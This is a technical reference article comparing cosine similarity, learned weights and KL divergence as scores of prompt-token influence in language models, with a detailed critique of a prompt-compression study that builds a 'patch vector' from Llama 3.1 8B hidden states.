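# Scoring the influence of prompt tokens on a language model: cosine similarity, weights and KL divergence compared

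## What a score for a prompt token measures

A token score measures how much one piece of a prompt influences a language model's output. Researchers usually display these scores as colours over the text to show which words appear to matter. This reference compares three ways to score a token: the cosine similarity between vectors inside the model, the weight with which the token's vector enters a sum, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between sets of next-word probabilities. These measures can rank the same words differently even when all are calculated correctly.

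People want token scores mostly to check whether a model relies on parts of the prompt that it shouldn't. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a request for legal advice in which the answer was sensitive to the person's name, although the name was irrelevant to the case.

### From prompt to output distribution

*Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues, 2026) colours several prompts, including "What is the capital of this country?", with all three kinds of score. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words but can also be word fragments or punctuation marks. With one token for each word and one for the question mark, this prompt has eight. A chat model receives a few more because the chat format surrounds the sentence with special marker tokens.

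The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in Ardoin and colleagues' experiments, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this model also has 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

Llama is a decoder, meaning a model that produces text from left to right, one token at a time. Each layer updates the vector at every position by adding two things to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step compactly:

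h(after layer ℓ) = h(after layer ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The hidden state is the vector h at one position after a given layer. This short question has eight tokens and the model has 32 layers, so there are 256 hidden states, which contain slightly more than a million numbers in total.

The feed-forward update uses only the vector at its own position, while the attention update can also use vectors from earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each attention head at position i computes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from every position up to and including i, using positive coefficients that add up to one. At "country", the seventh token, a head can therefore use the vectors from "What", "capital" and "this", but not from the question mark that follows.

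After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by a large matrix to get one raw number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. This produces the output distribution, a set of about 128,000 probabilities that sum to 1, with one for each possible next token. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

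### A position is not a word

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The word "capital" in the example therefore has the same hidden state in "What is the capital of this country?" and "What is the capital gains tax?", since the first four tokens match. Any score that uses only this state and a fixed reference will also be the same in both prompts, even though the word means different things in them.

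By contrast, all eight tokens feed into the state at the question mark, and in principle that state preserves the whole sentence. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard random initialisation and gradient training, two different prompts give different final-position states with probability one. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same final state. The result implies that the final state would be different without the word "this", but the difference could be very slight, and the result does not show that the model uses the word when it answers.

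In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how sensitive each hidden state in BERT was to small changes in each input token, and expressed each token's contribution as a share of the total. BERT has twelve layers, and its attention runs in both directions. The token at a state's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

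Brunner and colleagues could still recover 93% of the original tokens from the last-layer states with a simple linear map trained for the purpose. So a state can remain recognisable as that of "country" even when most of what shaped it came from other tokens. The percentages don't apply directly to a decoder, because there the first token's state depends on that token alone, while later positions have more and more context to mix in. The general trend probably holds, since *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) also found that early layers mix context into each state and that states from about the eighth layer on no longer correspond to recognisable input tokens.

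A score computed from a hidden state is a score for a position. If a display colours the question mark dark, the cause may be the punctuation or the seven words before it, and the reader can't tell which from the colour alone. Ardoin and colleagues make this distinction in their definitions, where the vector at position i is the hidden state "downstream of" the token, not the token's own vector.

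### The quantities themselves

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). Making b ten times longer doesn't change the cosine, because the factor of ten appears in both the numerator and the denominator. As a token score, the cosine compares the hidden state at one position with a reference vector.

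A weight is the coefficient with which a vector enters a sum. If h₁ to h_T are the hidden states of a prompt with T tokens, then

v = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_T h_T

and w_i is the weight-based score of position i. With weights of 0.7 on (3, 4) and 0.2 on (4, 3), the sum is (2.9, 3.4). The weights may come from a small network trained to choose them, or from the model's own attention coefficients.

KL divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

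KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, "Rome" and "Paris". One run of the model gives them the probabilities p = (0.9, 0.1) and another gives q = (0.5, 0.5). Then KL(p ‖ q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. In the other direction, KL(q ‖ p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats. The results differ because the average uses the probabilities of whichever distribution comes first. The mismatch on "Paris" counts for more in the second calculation because q gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, while p gives it only 0.1. A KL score is therefore incompletely defined unless its direction is reported. KL divergence is never negative, is zero only when the distributions are identical, and has no upper limit.

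To compare two sets of scores one needs a further number, since a cosine of 0.96 and a divergence of 0.368 nats share no scale. Spearman correlation gets round this by using only the rankings. Let d be the difference between a token's rank under one score and its rank under the other. For n tokens without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose one score ranks four tokens as "capital", "country", "What", "this", and a second score swaps the first two. Two tokens each move one place, so Σd² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. A ρ of 0.8 indicates good agreement over the whole list, even though the two scores rank different tokens as most important.

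### Resemblance, share and effect

Cosine similarity measures how closely the hidden state at a token's position resembles the reference vector. The weight measures how much of that state goes into the sum. KL divergence measures how much the model's output distribution changes when someone alters the token.

Cosine similarity measures how closely a vector's direction matches that of the reference vector, while a weight measures the vector's share in the weighted sum. They can differ even when the reference vector is the weighted sum itself. In the small example above, (4, 3) had a weight of 0.2 and (3, 4) a weight of 0.7, but their cosines with the sum (2.9, 3.4) are 0.98 and almost 1.00. The vector (4, 3) would point in much the same direction as the sum even if its weight were zero.

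Neither the cosine similarity nor the weight is calculated from the model's output. Many layers lie between a hidden state in the middle of the model and the output probabilities, and they may amplify a small difference or flatten a large one. Measuring a token's effect on the output therefore requires an intervention. In the simplest version, which Ferrando and colleagues describe among the perturbation methods, one removes the token, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the original answer drops. KL divergence extends the comparison from one answer to the full output distribution. Whether it tests the token's effect depends on which two runs produced the distributions.

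### Necessary and sufficient tokens

A token can also matter by being necessary or by being sufficient. If a safe opens only with two keys together, each key is necessary but neither is sufficient. If a house has two unlocked doors, either door is sufficient to get in, so neither is necessary.

A token is necessary if the output changes without it, and sufficient if it produces the output alone. People often repeat themselves in prompts, so a token can matter without being necessary. In "What is the capital, the seat of government, of this country?", deleting either "capital" or "seat of government" would probably leave the answer unchanged. A test that removes one piece at a time would then give both a low score, although the answer depends on the model having at least one of them.

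Tests for both properties exist. In *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) replace every word of the prompt with meaningless space tokens, then restore the real tokens in order of importance, a fifth of them at a time. They also start from the full prompt and remove the most important tokens first. They call the result of this removal test "Sufficiency", but in the sense used here it is a test of necessity, and the test that restores tokens bears on sufficiency.

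The same pair of tests works on hidden states. An experimenter can replace a state in a normal run with a foreign one and see what breaks, which Ferrando and colleagues call noising, or replace a state in a corrupted run with a normal one and see what recovers, which they call denoising. A state may well pass one test and fail the other.

### Choices that come before the score

A prompt token's score depends on which output the analyst wants to explain, so the analyst must choose that output first. Feng and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "Amanda was respected by some". The word "some" is decisive in explaining why the model continues with "waitresses" rather than "waitress", because it calls for a plural. To explain why the model continues with "waitress" rather than "pictures", the decisive word is "respected", since one respects people. A KL divergence over the whole vocabulary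 doesn't require the analyst to choose such a pair, but it merges grammar and meaning into one number.

The output may also be longer than one token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token answers, too many to write down the distribution over them. Comparing a single answer before and after a change to the prompt is not enough either, because a model that samples its words will often give two different answers to the same prompt. Rauba and colleagues therefore draw many answers from each version of the prompt and compare the two collections by similarity of meaning. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" then count as nearly the same, although their tokens differ.

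Scores that use hidden states also depend on the layer. Ardoin and colleagues use the states after layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. States after layer 2 or layer 30 would contain a different mixture of word and context, so there is no reason to expect the same colours. Deleting a token and measuring how the output changes doesn't require choosing a layer.

Then there is the comparison. A cosine needs a reference vector. An intervention needs something to put in the token's place, and the options are not equivalent:

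- Deletion shortens the prompt and moves every later token one position to the left.
- An experimenter who works on hidden states can substitute zeros, random noise, an average over many prompts or the state from one other prompt. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise may push the model into conditions that it never meets in ordinary use.
- Rauba and colleagues swap the token for its nearest neighbours in embedding space, which keeps the change small.
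- *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position but leaves its value open, so that any token in the vocabulary could stand there.

If the country is Italy, replacing "capital" with "currency" should change the answer from Rome to the euro, while replacing it with the misspelling "capitol" will most likely leave the answer as Rome. The word "capital" would therefore get a high score from the first replacement and a score near zero from the second, even though the prompt and the model are the same.

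## The experiment that computed all three scores on the same prompts

Ardoin and colleagues removed the whole prompt, rather than deleting or replacing single words, and tried to get the same effect from one vector. They wanted to save computation. Companies often place the same instructions in front of every user's question, and even if they store the intermediate results, each new token still has to attend to all the stored positions. A single vector would take much less computation. The researchers used the three token scores to study what that vector contained.

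### Building the patch vector

Ardoin and colleagues call the substitute a patch vector. They build and use it in four steps, here with the task of naming a country's capital:

1. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the instruction "Give me the capital city of a country I name". The researchers store the hidden state h_i at every position after layer 12.
2. A small neural network reads each hidden state separately and returns one number for it, the weight w_i.
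3. The researchers multiply each hidden state by its weight and add up the results: v = Σ w_i h_i. This is the patch vector.
4. They start a new run without the instruction. The system message contains only a placeholder token and the user message contains only "Italy". At layer 2 they overwrite the placeholder's hidden state with v, and the later layers run as usual. If the patch vector works, the model answers "Rome".

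The placeholder is the Unicode replacement character, the symbol that software shows when it can't read a character. It is always one token and has little meaning of its own.

The weighting network has four hidden layers and about 11 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in Llama. Training changes only the small network. It adjusts the weights so that Llama, with v in place, gives a higher probability to the correct answer. Unlike attention coefficients, the weights need not be positive or sum to one.

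Because the network processes one hidden state at a time, the weight of "capital" can't depend on the words after it, with one possible exception. The paper's table of training settings lists "mean centering" for this network but doesn't specify which mean. If the researchers subtracted the average of the prompt's own hidden states, every word in the prompt affects every weight.

They chose layers 12 and 2 by trying many pairs. Accuracy was highest when they took the hidden states from the middle of the model and inserted the sum at an early layer, perhaps because that leaves more layers to process the vector.

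*Unveiling LLMs* (2024) had already replaced a placeholder, the letter "x", with a weighted sum of hidden states, using weights based on part-of-speech tags. Ardoin and colleagues instead learn the weights from data.

### How well one vector replaces the prompt

The main test uses eleven simple tasks. The researchers trained the network on eight: capitals, country codes, continents, years of events, English-to-French translation, authors of artworks, antonyms and currencies. They held back French-to-English translation, chemical symbols and the addition of small numbers. The first version of the preprint, dated 9 July 2026, gives these accuracies in per cent:

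| What the model receives | Training data | Test data | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder only (masked prompt) | 32.55 | 34.03 | 18.45 |
| Patch vector from a transformer | 88.87 | 70.63 | 43.89 |
| Patch vector from learned weights | 89.23 | 85.35 | 63.01 |
| Full prompt | 85.75 | 86.92 | 94.95 |

The weighted sum recovers 97% of the difference between no instruction and the full instruction on the test data, and 58% on the unseen tasks. The transformer in the second row is a more flexible network that outputs the patch vector directly rather than forming a weighted sum. It does almost as well in training but much worse on everything else.

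The researchers also used ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options each. They compressed the question and left only the options visible. The weighted sum answered 77% of the test questions correctly and the transformer 48%, compared with about 25% for guessing. This is a harder test because every question is different and the vector has to hold the content of each one.

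These results make the weights worth examining, since they belong to a vector that reproduces much of the prompt's effect. But the accuracies are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The eight tasks have about 20 test pairs each, so there are about 160 distinct inputs. With 160 independent questions, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of almost three percentage points. The researchers used several wordings of each instruction, which adds some information, but they also sampled the answers at random and report no error bars. The difference of 1.57 points between the patch vector and the full prompt could easily be noise.

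The marking was also generous, because an output counts as correct if the target string occurs anywhere in it, ignoring case. One target in the paper is "FR", the country code for France, so a model that only repeated "France" would pass. The target for hydrogen is "H", which occurs in almost any English sentence. This rule may explain part of the 34% that the model reached with no instruction, and it makes the 63% on unseen tasks hard to interpret. It doesn't explain the large differences between the rows of the table, because it applies to all of them.

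On the training data, the patch vector scored 89.23% and the full prompt scored 85.75%. The patch vector can score higher because the training rewards correct answers, even when the original prompt would not have produced them. A large weight therefore indicates that a hidden state helped the model answer correctly during training, but not necessarily that the model relies on that state when it reads the full prompt.

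The comparison leaves out a plain average of the hidden states, also known as mean pooling. *Simple Context Compression* (2025) uses mean pooling as a compression method in its own right. Without that baseline, it's impossible to know how much of the 85.35% depends on the differences between the weights.

### Three scores for each token

In an appendix, Ardoin and colleagues define the scores of the token at position i as follows:

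- The **weight** is w_i, the number that the small network assigns to h_i.
- The **cosine similarity** is cos(v, h_i), with the patch vector as the reference.
- The **KL divergence** is KL(p_v ‖ p_i). Here p_v is the model's output distribution when v is in the placeholder's position, and p_i is the output distribution when h_i alone is there.

A high weight or a high cosine indicates that a token is important, whereas for the KL divergence a low value does, so the colours in the main figure need to be read with care. The caption assigns orange to positive values and blue to negative ones for all three scores, but a KL divergence can't be negative.

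The KL divergence is an injection score. It measures how closely one token's hidden state, inserted alone, reproduces a reference output. Suppose v gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and all other tokens together 0.1. If the hidden state of "capital" alone gives 0.8 and 0.2, its divergence from v is 0.04 nats, treating all other tokens as one outcome. If the hidden state of "this" alone gives 0.1 and 0.9, its divergence is 1.76 nats. With these invented numbers, "capital" reproduces the output of the whole patch vector much more closely than "this" does.

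The reference is the output from v, without any input from the full prompt. If v leads the model to answer "Milan", a hidden state that also leads to "Milan" gets the best score. On the unseen tasks, where the patch vector is wrong more than a third of the time, a token with a good KL score will often reproduce an error.

The main text and the figure caption describe this score differently, as the KL divergence "between" the patch vector and the token activations, meaning the hidden states themselves. Taken literally, that makes no sense, because hidden states aren't probability distributions. Their values can be negative and needn't sum to one. A softmax could turn them into distributions, but the paper mentions no such step. The appendix gives a formula that works, so it's probably the better guide to what the researchers computed.

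Both distributions in that formula depend on the input x that follows the placeholder, so the result can vary with the choice of input. A token might come close to the patch vector when the input is "Italy" but not when it is "Bolivia". Ardoin and colleagues don't specify which input they used for the coloured examples, or whether they averaged over several.

The length of the inserted vector may matter too. The patch vector is a sum of many weighted states, so it can be much longer or shorter than any one of them. In *Frozen LLMs are Native Decoders for High-Norm Semantic Vectors*, Zeng and Tan (2026) found that networks trained to compress text produce vectors about a hundred times longer than ordinary embeddings, and that an unmodified language model needs this length to decode them. If patch vectors behave similarly, the state of "capital" could get a poor KL score because it is too short,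 even though its direction is right.

An experimenter can control for vector length. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers inserted single hidden states into Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated the successful insertions with vectors of the same length whose direction differed by a set amount. Ardoin and colleagues report no comparable control for their KL score.

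### One question in a hundred wordings

Most of the evidence about which tokens score highly consists of coloured examples. To get a quantitative result, Ardoin and colleagues had a language model rephrase the question "What is the industry this company operates in?" in 100 ways, then looked for the token with the largest weight in each version.

In 85% of the versions it was "industry", "field" or "sector". That is far above chance, since a random choice among the original question's nine or so tokens would hit "industry" about one time in nine. The network had not seen this task in training, so it had learned something more general than to favour "capital" or "currency".

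They add that the largest weight fell on the final punctuation mark in "the remaining 10%" of cases, but the key noun's share was 85%, which leaves 5% unaccounted for. They also report that the question mark came second in 75% of cases "across all reformulations". If that means 75 of the 100 versions, the final punctuation mark came first or second in about 85 of them, roughly as often as the key noun came first. A summary that mentions only the nouns is therefore incomplete.

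Ardoin and colleagues explain the punctuation by attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever they mean. They cite *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) for this. That study used models fine-tuned to answer true, false or unknown to questions about short texts. It set the hidden states of either the punctuation marks or all the other tokens to zero, and didn't measure attention.

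In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of 12 layers. This was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of no layers in Gemma. The role of punctuation therefore varies widely between models, and Chauhan and colleagues did not test Llama.

Another explanation, which seems more likely for the weights, is that the hidden state at the question mark can contain a summary of the whole sentence. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on OLMo-2 models in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. They took the hidden state at the last token of an instruction, always a full stop or a colon, and put it in place of a filler token in a run that contained only the query. The correct answer then moved up in the model's ranking of next tokens, so the punctuation mark's hidden state held usable information about the instruction.

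The weighting network could well have learned to give such a state a large weight, however much attention the punctuation mark attracts. A sink with no information about the task would have been less useful in training. This is an inference from another model, though, and we can't tell from the 100 rewordings which explanation is right.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that inserting states from two layers at once often helped more than the sum of the two separate improvements. Any injection score that uses one state from one layer can therefore make a token look unimportant even if it contributes a lot in combination.

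The experiment with the rewordings has other limitations. It covers only one question, and Ardoin and colleagues give no accuracy for this task, so we don't know whether the patch vector that the weights describe worked. They don't define what makes a word semantically important, so they call the analysis a qualitative diagnostic. They also don't report the cosine similarities or KL divergences for the 100 versions.

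### Weights set by hand

Before training a network, the researchers had tried setting the weights by hand. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which continues text and has no chat format, with the prompt "Give me the capital city of a country I name:". They gave each token a weight of 0.1 times its position, so that later tokens counted for more, and then added 6 to the weights of "capital", "city" and the final colon.

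If each word is one token, "capital" gets 6.4, "city" 6.5 and the colon 7.1, while "country" gets only 0.8. The researchers scaled the sum to a length of one, multiplied it by 100,000 and inserted it at layer 2.

The model named the correct capital for 56.4% of the countries in the training set with the position weights alone, 80.2% with only the three selected tokens, and 85.1% with both.

The 80.2% directly shows that three hidden states can be enough for most of this task, but not that "capital" and "city" are responsible. The colon's state comes after the complete instruction and could have produced much of this result by itself, but the researchers didn't test it separately. They also didn't try another set of three tokens, such as "country", "I" and "name". Another reason for caution is that a rule that favours late positions and ignores meaning reached 56.4%.

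Ardoin and colleagues write that the learned weights are "consistent with" the hand-made ones, since both are large for key words and punctuation. This adds little support because the researchers decided in advance which tokens would get the extra 6, so only the accuracies are a finding. The method also failed to transfer to the chat model, where accuracy stayed near 5.9% whichever layer they used for the insertion. The learned weights in the accuracy table come from the chat model, so the two sets of weights describe different models and prompt formats.

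### Why the scores are not independent evidence

Ardoin and colleagues argue that "two independent metrics", the cosine similarity and the KL divergence, corroborate the weights, because both place the patch vector closest to the meaningful tokens with large weights.

Both metrics depend on the weights, because they take v as an input and the weights determine v. If the network mistakenly put a very large weight on "this", the patch vector would consist mostly of the hidden state at "this". Its cosine with that state would be high, and inserting that state alone would probably produce an output similar to the patch vector's. All three scores would identify "this" as influential, so their agreement would not reveal the mistake.

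The scores can still disagree, because resemblance, share and effect are different properties. Close agreement across many prompts would therefore be a useful finding about the model, but it wouldn't be further confirmation that the weights identify the right words.

It is also unknown how closely the three scores agree, because the paper shows coloured prompts but reports no correlation between any two scores. The appendix describes the figures as "qualitative evidence, rather than a causal analysis of individual tokens", which is more careful than the claim in the main text.

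The appendix also mentions that tokens near the start of a prompt are generally less similar to the patch vector than later ones, a pattern that has little to do with meaning. Some of this must come from position, since a late hidden state contains information about more of the sentence and the patch vector often includes a large share of the last hidden state. In the chat version of "What is the capital of this country?", the special marker tokens can also receive high weights or similarities. A ranking that favoured late tokens would match many of the coloured examples, and the figures don't separate that effect from higher scores for important words.

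Mean centring could also affect the comparison. If the researchers subtracted an average from the hidden states used to build v, the cosine depends on whether they subtracted it from h_i as well, which they don't specify.

Ardoin and colleagues call the weights interpretable by construction because anyone can read them off the sum without further analysis. They compare the weights with two established methods for estimating how much each input token contributes to the output. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a neutral starting point, while GEFA treats the model as a black box. They leave it to future work to determine whether the weights match the results of such methods.

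Attribution scores and the weights are likely to differ because attribution methods measure how the model responds to the prompt it received, whereas the weights describe how to build a substitute for that prompt. A weight of zero on "country" would mean that the patch vector doesn't use the hidden state at that position. The word could still be essential, because the question mark's state, which comes later and often has a large weight, may already contain information from it.

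## Cosine similarity between hidden states

Cosine similarity scores a token by comparing the hidden state at its position with a second vector, which the analyst has to choose. The meaning of the score depends mostly on that choice.

### Choosing the second vector

Ardoin and colleagues use the patch vector, so their score shows which positions resemble a vector that they built from those same positions.

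Another option is the hidden state of a word in the model's answer. *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* (Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2024) uses it to trace the words of an answer back to a document. The method joins the document, the question and the finished answer into one text, runs the model over it once and stores the hidden states of one layer. An answer token counts as copied if the cosine between its state and that of any document token is above a fixed threshold. For a longer phrase, the method averages the states of its tokens, finds the document tokens closest to that average and compares windows of text around them. The window with the highest cosine counts as the source.

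The method finds sources fairly well. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested it with Qwen2 7B on two datasets in which people had marked the correct source. It picked the right passage 80.4% of the time on QuoteSum and the right sentence 67.1% of the time on VERI-GRAN. GPT-4, prompted with two worked examples, had scored 90.6% on QuoteSum and 62.1% on VERI-GRAN.

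A passage can match the answer without having caused it. In one of Phukan and colleagues' examples, the question asks which process releases nitrogen gas into the atmosphere, and the word "denitrification" appears in both the document and the answer. Its hidden states in the two places will probably have a high cosine similarity because the word is the same and the surrounding text is about the same subject. The similarity could be just as high if the model had learned the fact in training and made no use of the document. Deleting the document and asking again would help to settle whether the model used it, but the method doesn't include this test. Phukan and colleagues also restricted their study to words copied verbatim, for which a high cosine similarity is least surprising.

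Ding and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. Averaging over a phrase blurs the differences between its words, and a decoder's state contains no information from the text that follows. They give the example of a company that earned "one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively". At the word "one", the state can't yet contain the year, so its cosine similarity may not distinguish a document about 2012 from one about 2013.

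*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced a cosine score that does involve an intervention, called value zeroing. The transformed vectors that an attention head adds up are known as value vectors. The researchers set the value vector of token j to zero in every head of a layer and leave the coefficients unchanged. They then recompute the state at position i and compare it with the original:

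score of token j for position i = 1 − cos(h_i, h_i without j)

Here a high cosine means the token made little difference, whereas in Ardoin and Phukan it raises the token's score.

Value zeroing measures a token's effect on a hidden state, which can differ from its effect on the output. To compare the two, the researchers used sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" and hid the verb. They blanked out one remaining word at a time and recorded how far the probability of "do" fell relative to "does". The Spearman correlation between these drops and the value-zeroing scores, combined over all layers, was 0.26 for standard BERT and 0.31 for a version fine-tuned on the task. No other method in the comparison did better, but the agreement is weak. The experiments covered only BERT and similar encoders, in which attention runs in both directions.

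One can also change the text and measure the similarity in a different model. Thoughtworks' *A surprisingly effective way to estimate token importance in LLM prompts*, an undated blog post, describes deleting each token in turn, sending the shortened prompt to an embedding model (which turns a whole text into one vector) and comparing the result with the original vector. On most of the five prompts tested, the scores agreed well with integrated gradients calculated on GPT-2. Oddly, embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002 model agreed better than GPT-2's own embeddings did. This suggests that the method estimates how much a word contributes to the meaning of a text, which may differ from how much a given model relies on that word.

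### The argument in *Finding the Evidence*

Xiao, Han and colleagues make an unusually explicit case for cosine similarity in *Finding the Evidence* (2026). They work on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student writes solutions, mostly to maths problems, and the teacher's probabilities provide a correction at each token. Xiao and colleagues wanted to train only on the tokens that matter.

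They start with the 20% of tokens at which the student's output distribution is most spread out. These are often words such as "therefore" that steer the reasoning, and the researchers call them decisions. They then look for evidence, meaning the intermediate steps that support a decision. Each remaining token j gets the highest cosine between its state and that of any decision i, measured in the last layer:

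a_j = max cos(h_i, h_j)

The tokens come from the student's own solution, but the argument would also apply to prompt tokens. The argument is that states with a cosine near 1 give nearly the same next-token distribution, and that concepts are directions in the space of hidden states, so the hidden states of tokens in the same reasoning step point in a similar direction.

### Whether similar states give similar outputs

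Xiao and colleagues infer from the matrix multiplication at the end of the model that two hidden states with a cosine similarity near 1 lead to almost the same predictions.

Two final hidden states with a cosine of exactly 1 give the same next-token probabilities in Llama and Qwen models, but only because these models normalise the state before multiplying it by the output matrix to get a score for each token. Without this step, the length of the state would also affect the probabilities. Suppose the score for "Rome" is 1 higher than the score for "Milan". Considering only these two words, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the state were twice as long, the gap would be 2 and the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, even though the cosine between the two states is 1. To normalise a state, the model divides it by the root mean square of its entries, which gives every state the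 same length, and then rescales each dimension by a learned factor. Two states that point in the same direction therefore become identical.

With 4,096 dimensions, the length after the division is √4096 = 64. The distance between two vectors of length r is

‖a − b‖ = r √(2(1 − cos(a, b)))

For a cosine of 0.99 this gives 64 × √0.02, or about 9. Suppose that the gap between "Rome" and "Milan" equals the state's component along one direction, and that this component is 2. "Rome" then has a probability of 0.88. If a third of the difference between the two states, or about 3, lies along that direction and points towards "Milan", the component falls from 2 to −1. The second state then gives "Milan" a probability of 0.73, although its cosine with the first is 0.99.

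This example assumes that the difference lies in an unfavourable direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random difference of length 9 would typically change the component by only about 9/64, or 0.14, which is too little to matter here, so the premise is reasonable for random noise. But the states of a trained model don't differ at random, because training pushes them along the directions that separate one next word from another. The cosine measures the size of the difference but not whether it lies in a direction that affects the answer.

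The premise also applies only to the last layer, whereas Ardoin and colleagues take their states from the middle of the model.

A more basic problem is that the model's prediction at an influential token may be quite different from the answer. In "The capital of Italy is", the model has to predict "is" at "Italy" and "Rome" at "is". The last-layer states at these two positions probably point in rather different directions, yet replacing "Italy" with "France" would change the answer. Conversely, in "The Pope lives in Rome. The capital of Italy is", the states at "in" and at the final "is" both lead to "Rome", so their cosine may well be high, but the model would presumably still answer "Rome" without the first sentence.

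*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids the mismatch by representing each context token by the hidden state just before it, from which the model predicts that token. It then measures the straight-line distance, rather than the cosine, between this state and the one from which the model predicts the answer. But only a context token identical to the answer token can get a positive score at this step, so "Italy" would still not get one.

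### Concepts as directions

The second premise is known as the linear representation hypothesis. For instance, if a model encodes Italy as a direction, states that involve Italy have a component along that direction. Xiao and colleagues add that grammatical role takes up only a small part of a space with, say, 2,048 dimensions, and that the content of the reasoning dominates. The states for "therefore" in two different derivations should then be dissimilar, while the states for "therefore" and an intermediate step in the same derivation should be similar.

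The hypothesis implies that a concept has a direction, but not that the component along this direction is long, so it doesn't establish that content dominates. A single dimension can contribute most of a vector's length. For example, suppose two states are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the first entry is common to all tokens and the other two encode content. The content parts are at right angles, but the cosine between the full vectors is 100/101, or about 0.99.

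Measuring two hidden states' components along a concept's direction is a better way to tell whether they share that concept than taking their cosine similarity. But it requires finding the direction first. Cosine similarity doesn't, which is probably much of its appeal.

### Shared reasoning as shared direction

For the third premise, Xiao and colleagues rely on probing studies, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a property from hidden states. According to these studies, deep layers encode mainly meaning and function, and less about syntax. The original studies used encoders. Xiao and colleagues write that later research confirmed the result for decoders, but they don't cite any of it.

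A classifier can detect a property that accounts for only a small component of the hidden state. For example, Brunner and colleagues' linear map recovered most tokens from BERT's last layer, although a token's own contribution there was usually small. Successful probing therefore doesn't show that a property determines the state's overall direction, which is what cosine similarity compares.

The training results are indirect evidence for the method as a whole. Xiao and colleagues combine the cosine with the disagreement between student and teacher into one score, and train on the decisions plus the tokens that score highest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, this gave an average accuracy of 20.07% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 19.65% when they chose the additional tokens by cosine alone and 19.36% by disagreement alone.

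The cosine thus adds 0.71 points to the disagreement score, but about two-thirds of this comes from one benchmark, AIME 2024. The student attempted each of its 30 problems eight times, so the accuracies of 4.58% and 1.67% correspond to 11 and 4 correct answers out of 240, a difference of seven.

A token can also be useful to train on without having influenced the decision. The ablations don't control for distance in the text. One token in five is a decision, so most other tokens are close to one, and choosing tokens only for their closeness to a decision might work equally well. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that interventions on individual positions would better support the distinction between decisions and evidence.

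### Why unrelated tokens can have similar states

Distance in the text affects cosine similarity because neighbouring states in a decoder have almost the same context. In "What is the capital of this country?", a high cosine between the states at "country" and the question mark would not be surprising even if both tokens had little influence. This may be one reason Ardoin and colleagues found later tokens closer to the patch vector. A sensible control would be to compare each cosine with the average for positions equally far apart in unrelated texts.

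Even distant tokens can have a high cosine, because hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. Suppose that every state consists of the same vector m and an individual part r, and that the individual parts are at right angles to m and to each other. If they all have the same length, the cosine between any two states is

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖r‖²)

If m is three times as long as r, this equals 0.9, even though the two tokens' individual parts have nothing in common.

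*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) reported that the expected cosine between randomly chosen token states tends to be close to 1, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction. Its token scores instead use the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of two vectors.

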